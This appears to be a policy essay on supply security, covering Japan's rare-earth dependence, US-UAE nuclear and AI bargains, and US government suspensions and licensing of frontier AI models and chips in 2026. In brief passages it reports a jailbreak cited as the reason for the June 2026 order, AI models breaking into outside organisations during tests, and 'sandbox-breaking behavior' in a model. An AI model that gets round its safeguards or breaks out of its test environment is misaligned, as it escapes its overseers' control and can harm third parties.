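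The latest deal, in March 2026, requires JARE to buy 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, for at least $110 a kilogram, according to Particle News. If the market price fell to $70, Japan would pay $200 million a year above the market price for this insurance. If the price rises above $150, JARE gets back 30 percent of the excess, up to $10 million a year. If that share applies to all 5,000 tonnes, JARE reaches the cap at a price of about $157. Japan therefore takes most of the risk of a low price and recovers little when the price is high. The US Defense Department promised the same minimum price to an American producer, MP Materials, in July 2025.

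Iran also invested in a supplier in return for fuel, through its share of the Eurodif enrichment plant, but received none. Japan's investment in Lynas has worked better, partly because it was outside China, the country whose restrictions Japan feared. Lynas is Australian and ships to Japan from Malaysia, so China cannot block the deliveries by refusing an export licence.

### How far the dependence fell

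According to Vekasi, China supplied more than 90 percent of Japan's rare earth imports by quantity between 2005 and 2010, and around 60 percent in early 2018. Seaman puts the share imported directly from China in 2010 at 82 percent. A timeline that Caixin Global labels as AI-generated gives 58 percent for 2024. If that is right, most of the decline in China's share came between 2010 and 2018.

The import figures also overstate the change, because many of the rare earths that Japan bought from Vietnam in those years had come from Chinese mines. The totals are also a poor measure of Japan's supply of heavy rare earths, for which it had hardly any alternative to China. Lynas did not begin producing them commercially until 2025, almost fifteen years after the halt. Sojitz started importing them later that year but would not disclose the volumes, according to *Japan's Sojitz begins importing heavy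 rare earths from Australia*.

Vekasi also asked whether the political shock caused Japan to diversify, or whether quotas and prices would have done so anyway. She used monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 to compare Japan with the United States, which faced the same quotas. On her scale, where 0 means a single supplier and values near 1 mean many, both countries started at about 0.2. Japan rose to about 0.6, while the United States rose and then fell back to about 0.4. In her statistical model, the halt accounts for diversification by Japan beyond what quotas and prices explain.

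The comparison is imperfect because China briefly held up American shipments too and Japan had more industry at risk. But the result fits the earlier model of a state deciding whether to build. The halt raised Japan's estimate of *p*, the yearly chance of a cut-off, so alternatives that had looked too expensive became worth paying for.

### Did the market solve the problem?

By 2015 there was a good case that the free market had helped defeat China's attempt to corner the rare-earth trade. Beattie argued that it had done as much as trade law, and that Chinese companies had contributed by evading their own government's quotas. The argument returned when China imposed new controls. In 2023 Tim Worstall wrote in The Diplomat that Western countries would need "a few years, at most" to replace Chinese gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. A 2025 opinion article in the Wall Street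 Journal called the 2010 episode "the rare-earth crisis that never was".

The controls since 2023 have been a harder test. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips. American companies can soften the effect of such a ban by buying through third countries, as long as China sells to those countries.

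That option was weaker in 2025. After China restricted rare-earth exports that April in response to American tariffs, carmakers in Japan, India, Europe and North America warned of magnet shortages, according to TRT World's *Did China really 'ban' rare-earth exports?* (2025). China later announced broader controls, but after a truce with the United States it suspended them until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover seven medium and heavy rare earths that matter to weapons makers, according to Mondaq's *Breaking China's Stranglehold*.

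In the six months after the truce, China exported more rare earth magnets than in any of the previous four years, though it distributed them unevenly among its trading partners (Evenett 2026, in *Divide and Rule*). Most of the relief therefore came from China's decision to sell again, which still mattered despite the new suppliers.

Japan faced a second cut-off after its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a conflict over Taiwan could lead Japan to deploy troops. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the American think tank FDD (2026), China did not formally announce a halt in rare earths, as in 2010. But Chinese customs data showed that exports to Japan of dysprosium, terbium, yttrium oxide and gallium had stopped in December, apart from a few tiny shipments of yttrium. The stoppage had lasted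 at least four months when OODA Loop's *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* described it.

Markets and Japanese subsidies reduced dependence on China for the more common rare earths, but reduced it much less for the heavy ones, even with fifteen years' warning. Worstall's forecast for gallium has also not come true so far, since Japan still relied overwhelmingly on China for it in 2026. A stock equal to 90 days of imports, the standard for oil, would have lasted through the ten-week stoppage in 2010, but would have run out in the 2026 stoppage unless Japan had other supplies or used less.

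### The American reserve

President Trump announced a $12 billion mineral stockpile, Project Vault, on 2 February 2026. The US Export-Import Bank, a government lender, is lending up to $10 billion over 15 years, and private investors are providing $1.67 billion. The government plans to store 60 materials around the country. The government's older National Defense Stockpile holds 37 materials, worth about $1.15 billion, for national emergencies.

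Vault belongs to an independent company and works more like a shared warehouse than the government's oil reserve. A manufacturer commits to buy certain materials at a set price and pays its share of the interest and storage costs. It can use its own materials in normal times if it replaces them, and it can draw on the whole stockpile in a major disruption, according to Mondaq. The Atlantic Council's *Key questions on how Project Vault can secure minerals supplies* says that Vault will sell the minerals back to the companies that made commitments, not on the open market.

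Vault's members pay for their own protection, which avoids the free-riding that oil stocks allow. But a small company that cannot afford to join gets almost no protection, and a foreign government has no claim. The published terms also include no rule for dividing a scarce metal if several members want all of it.

Project Vault was still at an early stage in the autumn. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion in September to find and stockpile minerals. In mid-October Vault's executive chairman, Brett Lambert, said it would probably soon announce loans of several hundred million dollars, perhaps as much as $1 billion, to more than a dozen manufacturers, with another dozen or so to follow. He would not name the companies, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026).

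Baskaran told The Indian Express that Vault could buy some of its minerals from China "in the medium term" (*The bank Trump is relying on for rare-earth minerals*, 2026). Buying from China before any export cutoff is reasonable, but China issues the export licences and could refuse them to a buyer it knows is stockpiling.

### Why minerals are harder to stockpile than oil

A country can store rare earths in little space. If 8,500 tonnes was nearly 30 percent of Japan's annual demand, a year's supply was about 29,000 tonnes, which would fit in one cargo ship. Buying that much is difficult, because a single large purchase can move prices in such a small market. Divided equally, Vault's $12 billion would be $200 million for each of its 60 materials. Japan's yearly commitment to Lynas for neodymium-praseodymium comes to $550 million at the minimum price. American defence companies have already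 warned that Vault could cause intense competition for scarce materials and raise their prices, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026).

Planners also have to guess which materials will run short. Refineries can process more than one kind of crude, within limits, but a factory that has run out of dysprosium cannot use cerium instead. A reserve that looks large in dollars or tonnes may contain only a few weeks' supply of the one metal that a supplier withholds. Needs also change. Sanderson (2026) notes in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* that Chinese magnet makers are reducing their use of heavy rare earths, which could leave a stockpile with metal that manufacturers no longer want.

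The bottleneck is usually processing and manufacturing rather than ore. China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths but does 90 percent of the chemical processing, and it depends on Myanmar for some of its heavy rare earths. Other factories then turn the processed oxides into metal and alloy, grind the alloy to powder and sinter it (fuse it with heat) into a solid magnet. Sanderson finds that countries outside China have lost expertise at each of these later steps. Only one company outside Asia, Less Common Metals in England, makes rare earth metal.

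A government therefore has to choose to stockpile minerals in a form its own factories can use, much as the IAEA had to choose between uranium hexafluoride and finished fuel. Japan is the largest magnet maker outside China, so it can use a stock of dysprosium oxide. A country that makes cars but not magnets would need finished magnets in the sizes its current motors take, and might have to replace them when its carmakers changed their designs.

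## The UAE's nuclear and AI bargains with the United States

An importer can also gain access by negotiating directly with a supplier state and accepting limits on what it builds or buys. The United Arab Emirates has done this twice with the United States, for nuclear power in 2009 and for AI chips since 2024.

### What the UAE gave up in 2009

American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have a 123 agreement with Washington. The UAE first signed one in January 2009, after announcing in a 2008 policy paper that it would import its fuel. NucNet's *UAE and US sign 123 agreement on nuclear energy* reports that Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, praised the UAE for importing fuel instead of developing expensive technology that could help spread weapons.

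The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to turn this policy into a legal ban. Article 7 of the final version, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), forbids enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the UAE. No American partner had accepted such a ban in this kind of agreement before, and it became known as the gold standard. Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol, which the UAE had to bring into force before the United States would license any exports.

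The agreement took effect in December 2009 for 30 years, but the ban may last longer because it continues as long as usable nuclear material or equipment supplied under the agreement remains in the country. The UAE's only nuclear power plant, at Barakah, contains American equipment and could run into the 2080s.

In return, the UAE got legal access to American reactors, parts and fuel, though not to enrichment technology. It also got American cooperation on the reactors it eventually bought from South Korea, which are based on an American design. Those four reactors, at Barakah, now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

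The UAE probably gave up little by accepting the ban. It had no enrichment programme, and a plant to serve four reactors would have been expensive, so in the earlier model *K* was probably above *pL*. The UAE got diplomatic credit for restraint it had already chosen, so its agreement is only weak evidence that an American offer can persuade a country to drop a plant it wants.

### Why the agreement does not guarantee fuel

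The UAE promised that it "shall not" possess enrichment plants, while the United States promised only that it "shall endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps towards a reliable fuel supply. The agreement reserves no stock of fuel and sets no trigger or deadline for delivery. If fuel fails to arrive, the UAE can ask for negotiations but has no right to arbitration. Each American export also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose chairman reminded the president of this while reviewing the agreement.

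Two smaller promises are more useful. When the governments agree how much enriched uranium the UAE may hold, they must take into account that it cannot make its own. The United States also promised not to seek a commercial advantage by withholding its consent to activities such as reprocessing abroad.

The UAE's real protection is its supply contracts. In August 2012 its nuclear company, ENEC, announced agreements with six suppliers: ConverDyn, Uranium One, Urenco, Rio Tinto, Tenex and Areva. ENEC valued the agreements at about $3 billion and expected them to fuel Barakah for 15 years from 2017. Three of the suppliers could enrich uranium, so losing one of them would not have stopped the reactors. The suppliers were slightly less diverse than they looked, because Russia's Rosatom controlled both Tenex and Uranium One. A single South Korean company made the initial fuel assemblies, so the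 UAE faced the same fabrication risk that limits the IAEA bank.

The agreement includes a clause in which the United States confirmed that the UAE's conditions would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better agreement, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about an amendment. Washington can refuse any change, in which case the ban stays in force.

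### Saudi Arabia's better terms

The United States once expected Saudi Arabia to make a similar promise. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that Saudi Arabia and Bahrain had agreed in preliminary arrangements in 2008 not to pursue these technologies. Taiwan accepted a legal ban in its own agreement a few years later, while Vietnam only stated that it intended to rely on the market for fuel. Saudi Arabia refused to make its pledge binding, and talks lasted more than a decade.

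The energy ministers of the two countries completed the signing of a 123 agreement on 22 July 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026), which has examined the text, describes a route to enrichment in several steps:

1. The two governments conduct a two-year study of enrichment and conversion.
2. If both then agree in writing, uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched to 5 percent.
3. After another joint study, the limit may rise to 20 percent.

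The United States would not share certain data, such as centrifuge designs. According to press reports, American companies might build and run a "black box" plant that Saudi staff could not enter. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study rejected an American-built plant. Two confidential letters may contain the details.

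Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Under a separate safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors would get access at short notice, normally 24 hours, but only to sites where Saudi Arabia and the United States cooperate. The Arms Control Association concludes that inspectors apparently could not demand access to a suspected secret site elsewhere. Allowing inspectors to demand such access is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol.

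A day after the agreement was signed, Trump wrote that Saudi Arabia would first have to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, and that there would be "no enrichment of material", according to Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner*. The text he sent to Congress on 24 August contains neither condition. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month, but said the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could still hamper it.

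Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia would build reactors anyway, with Russia or China if not with the United States. In Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, Jennifer Gordon says American involvement preserves influence over the programme. In the same collection, Matthew Kroenig supports closer ties but wants the study to conclude that Saudi Arabia can import its fuel. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) opposes the whole agreement, partly because it contains no ban like the Emirati one.

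Competition is a better argument for selling reactors than for allowing enrichment. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies are bidding for the first two Saudi reactors, but neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it. A fuel guarantee might not persuade Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment. American intelligence agencies believe the country has not ruled out nuclear weapons, according to a Washington Post report cited in Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*.

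The UAE now has stricter terms than a neighbour that held out for longer. This gives it grounds to request the talks its agreement provides for, though reports that it wants to renegotiate the agreement are unconfirmed. Other importers, including South Korea, may conclude that waiting brings better terms, which would make it harder for Washington to obtain the same promise again.

### Microsoft, G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus

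The second bargain began with G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used to work closely with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and American officials worried that advanced technology would reach China through the company. G42 sold its Chinese investments and promised to remove Chinese equipment.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances on protecting data centres, checking customers and complying with American export rules. Microsoft thus became both G42's business partner and one of the main parties responsible for safeguarding the American technology that G42 uses.

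The two governments made a larger arrangement in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned campus with 5 gigawatts of AI data centres, which G42 would build with American partners. The United States had just withdrawn planned chip quotas, so it could set the UAE's share of chips by negotiation.

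In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The White House said at the time that the Emirati-financed American centres would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should cost $30 billion. If later phases cost the same per gigawatt and the UAE financed equal capacity in the United States, the full plan would require about $300 billion. The investment could earn a return, but it still makes access much more expensive to arrange than an ordinary chip purchase.

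The campus is on Emirati land, but the 2025 plan reserved its capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. In the first phase, called Stargate UAE, G42 builds the data centre and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, operate it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says it will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

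### Megawatts and chips

Most of the campus is still only planned. Stargate UAE accounts for 1 of the 5 gigawatts, and only its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this part as almost finished, while Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, still described it as expected by the end of the year. No capacity on the campus had therefore been confirmed as working at that point, although Microsoft and other companies already had data centres elsewhere in the country.

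At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand. That is close to the output of all four reactors at Barakah, which the nuclear bargain made possible.

The plan may change before the rest is built. During the 2026 war, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April it named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say the UAE will probably spread the capacity across the country and may put some of it underground, though G42 says work is progressing as planned. An American promise to supply chips would not help if the data centre were destroyed, and the American presence may make an attack more likely.

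The chip numbers are just as easy to confuse, because some describe ambitions and others describe licences:

- In May 2025 the governments discussed up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE.
- In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.
- Microsoft said the same month that it had brought in computing power equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. It had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. These are measures of performance, so the number of newer chips is much smaller.

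None of these figures is the number of chips operating at the campus. Each GB300 would use about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, so G42's 35,000 would use some 70 megawatts, about a third of the first stage's capacity. The full 5 gigawatts would power roughly 2.5 million of these chips, which would take five years to deliver at the rate discussed in 2025.

### The terms side by side

The governments do not appear to have published the full terms of the arrangement, so the AI column combines their announcements with the normal rules for American chip exports.

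| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | AI arrangements since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UAE renounced | Enrichment and reprocessing on its territory | AI ties with China |
| What the United States supplied | Legal access to reactors, parts and fuel; a promise to try to keep fuel available | Chip licences, cloud services and companies to operate data centres |
| Who verifies | The IAEA; American inspectors could step in if it stopped applying safeguards | The US government, with Microsoft and other American operators |
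| What ends the deal | A material violation by either side lets the other stop cooperation at once and terminate on 90 days' notice | Washington can refuse or withdraw licences |
| What the UAE keeps | Its reactors and fuel, except American-supplied items that Washington reclaims at market value; the ban can continue | Buildings, power supply, its own models and probably chips it has bought; not new chips or American-run services |

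The nuclear agreement protects the UAE against a sudden change of policy better than a chip licence does. If a violation was accidental and the UAE can fix it, the United States must try to give it time to do so. The United States must also pay for anything it takes back. Chip licences are not known to carry similar protections. But each new nuclear export still needs an American licence, so the agreement's added protection mostly covers what the UAE already has.

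### How far the parallel holds

In the nuclear bargain, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium itself. It can still buy enriched uranium from France, Russia or Urenco, so losing American fuel need not stop its reactors. In the AI bargain, it agreed to turn away from the main alternative to American technology. A replacement would therefore be harder to find, which raises *L*, the loss from an American cut-off in the earlier model.

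The AI bargain also contains no known ban on developing models. The UAE already trains its own, including the Falcon series from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi. A university there and G42 released another, K2 Think, in September 2025. They built its first version on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a promise to remove Chinese hardware had not ended the use of Chinese AI. A ban on developing models would be difficult to enforce because developers can adapt a downloaded model on computers that also do ordinary work, whereas enrichment requires special plants that inspectors can look for.

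Supporters say the AI deal binds the UAE to the United States, much as Gordon says of the Saudi nuclear agreement. American companies run the equipment, and Emirati customers build their systems around it. The supporters' warning that Huawei would otherwise fill the gap was weaker when the governments made the deal. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, less than half of what the UAE hoped to import each year. Chinese output may grow, but the UAE then had no other source of enough chips for a campus this size.

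Critics see the UAE as a future competitor. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The deal gives his company experience of building very large data centres, which would remain useful if relations with Washington worsened. G42 would still need replacement chips, because a data centre becomes outdated within a few years, while a reactor can run for decades. The UAE is therefore unlikely to become independent of American chips soon, but an Emirati company could compete with American ones while relying on Nvidia.

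Others fear that chips or their computing power will reach China. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the deal was made, answered that large racks of chips are hard to smuggle and that inspectors can count them. This addresses theft well, but not remote rental through a front company, which would leave every rack in place. Checks on customers, which Microsoft and G42 promised in 2024, matter more for that risk, but they depend on companies that want to sell the capacity.

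The clearest difference between the two bargains is that the 2009 nuclear agreement kept the UAE from building enrichment plants, while the AI deal helps it build data centres at home. Those data centres may not make the UAE much more independent. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to help plan production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). ADNOC will use OpenAI's platform to coordinate that work, and an American order to withdraw the service could take effect long before any chip in Abu Dhabi needed replacing.

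## How access to AI models and chips was cut or limited

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced American AI chips most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it that May and negotiated with governments individually, as it did with the UAE. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not formally cancel the rule until November 2026, when it noted that the rule "has never been enforced". No importer therefore lost chips to the quotas. The interruption of June 2026 did take effect, but it affected models instead of chips, and customers had no time to prepare.

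### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, which is essentially Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

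Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone. It has since updated its privacy policy to allow for collecting users' nationality. If it does collect this, a future order could cut off only foreigners. The US government would then face fewer complaints from American customers and might be more willing to issue such an order.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites reports that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The order came about a day later.

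Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, this revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a frontier model.

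Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. It is hard to judge who was right, because the government did not publish its evidence and it is unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim.

The two sides were already in dispute. Anthropic had tried to restrict what the Pentagon could do with its models, and in March the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Rasser acknowledges that some people would call the June order retaliation, but his case for reform doesn't depend on that. Whatever the motive, foreign customers lost access because of a conflict between Washington and an American company, so a good record of their own would not have protected them. The nuclear fuel assurances were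 mostly meant for a different case, a dispute between the supplier state and the customer.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. When a foreigner sends a question to a model on American servers, the software stays in the United States, so it is unsettled whether this counts as an export. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

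### How the suspension ended

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter described by DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds broader than fixing one jailbreak.

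Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A customer planning to rely on American models therefore has to allow for a repeat of the June withdrawal.

The suspension lasted 18 days and probably did most customers only modest harm. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so many users could return to whatever they had used the week before. Losing a model that a company had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. In terms of the variables defined earlier, the episode gave buyers a reason to raise their estimate of *p*, the chance of a cut-off, but it is a poor guide to *L*, the loss from a serious one.

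### Who chose the recipients afterwards

While the order was in force, other governments sought an exemption. At the G7 summit in France on 16 June, delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Its sources said the partners could be countries or companies. This distinction would matter a lot to an importing country, because as a partner it could choose which of its hospitals or banks most needed access, whereas Washington would make that choice if the partners were companies. The G7 is not known to have adopted a scheme.

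The White House appears to have kept control over who gets access. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. It had not originally planned this, according to a Politico account cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI accepted the limit but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

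The rules behind these decisions are mostly secret. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary government review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. A foreign bank that wants access to Mythos cannot find out what would qualify it, whereas countries can read the eligibility conditions for the IAEA fuel bank.

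Access had widened somewhat by the end of the year. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its own verification programme, with permitted uses that vary by tier. The Indian company Data Ingenious announced on 21 November that it had access, but The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose its tier. Large business customers outside the programme can use the model through a tool that scans code for flaws. It is unclear whether the White House still approves individual recipients.

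### European and British access

Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The June order interrupted talks over the type and scope of access, and foreign institutions' access remained unresolved after the order ended. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

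The order was in force for 18 of the roughly hundred days that ENISA waited, so lifting it alone could not have given the agency quick access. ENISA had alternatives from OpenAI. The Commission said in July that the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, and by September ENISA was also testing the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

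Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

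Later that month Politico reported a likely reason. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. An American official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or American agencies had finished testing Astra first.

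The White House reversed the decision in October, according to press reports relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports. AISI also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

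### The chip licences of November 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company waiting for permission to buy its own chips might still be able to rent computing power from a US company's data centre in Malaysia.

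The rule also restricts what foreign data centres do with chips they already have. A centre needs a licence if it provides more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China, Russia or about 20 other places. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or they risk losing future shipments, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A country with chips on its own soil therefore depends more on American decisions than it may have thought.

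### The security case and the allies' complaint

A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so it matters who has it first. The American official quoted by Politico said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received new models. Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it first gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their software. By autumn 2026 there was also evidence of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

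For chips, the concern is that Chinese companies can rent access abroad to chips they cannot import. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Allies mostly object to how the United States uses its control. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards instead of having controls imposed on them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied testers and defenders weakens preparation for a crisis that would cross borders. Allies still get some of the benefit, because Mozilla uses Claude models to find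 flaws in its Firefox browser and the repairs protect users in every country. But those repairs don't protect software that only a European bank runs, and in June no European bank had access to Mythos.

A short head start for American agencies seems reasonable if it has a deadline and partners know about it in advance. The order of 12 June is harder to defend, because it cut off existing users without giving the developer detailed reasons. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review models, with emergency powers and a way for allies to recognise one another's findings. Until something like that exists, some governments will prepare for another cut-off. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that stands to gain if they do, told Axios that they would use American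 technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

### What caused each interruption

| Case | Cause | Warning | Duration | Who was affected | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip quotas, 2025 | Supplier state's rule | Months | Never enforced | No buyer lost chips | None needed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Supplier state's order | 90 minutes | 18 days | All users, including Americans | Opus 4.8; other companies' models |
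| ENISA's wait for Mythos, 2026 | Negotiations, then the June order | None for the order | Over three months | ENISA | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| British early testing, autumn 2026 | Supplier state's reported request | None announced | About six weeks | AISI | Mythos 5; GPT-6 Astra |
| Chip licences, November 2026 | Supplier state's rule | 3 days; 90 for existing data centres | In force in early December | Buyers in five countries; centres with large Chinese customers | Capacity rented from American companies |
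| Delay of Mythos, early 2026 | Developer's safety decision | No existing users to warn | Four months | Anyone outside the selected group | Anthropic's earlier models |

A guarantee covering only restrictions imposed by formal order would not have applied to the British case, because the White House reportedly made a private request and Anthropic decided what to release. Chinese customs offices similarly stopped rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010 without an announced ban. A guarantee covering only models already in use would not have helped either, since AISI kept the older models but lost early access to the new one.

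Developers' own restrictions are a harder problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to release Mythos widely in February 2026 but took four more months to build protections against misuse, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Few governments would want a guarantee that forced a company to release a model it considered dangerous. But a guarantee with a general safety exception would not have covered the June order, because Washington justified that order on security grounds too. Someone would have to judge whether the danger was real, and do so within hours to help a customer given 90 minutes' notice.

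Providers can also restrict access without cutting it off completely, by giving customers weaker answers to some requests. When Fable 5.2 blocks a risky cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 4.8. It uses Opus 5 for blocked biology requests.

None of these cases began with a shortage of computing capacity. The November licences could still cause one. Dechert warns that the timing of approvals can affect construction schedules and access to computing power. As in an oil emergency, a guarantee would then need a rule for sharing capacity between foreign customers and those in the country where the data centres are.

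## Which AI goods can be held in reserve

An oil importer can prepare for a cut-off by filling its tanks, but a buyer of foreign AI first has to decide what to hold in reserve. It could buy chips, working data-centre capacity, prepaid computing time, a copy of a model's weights, or a promise of service from a developer.

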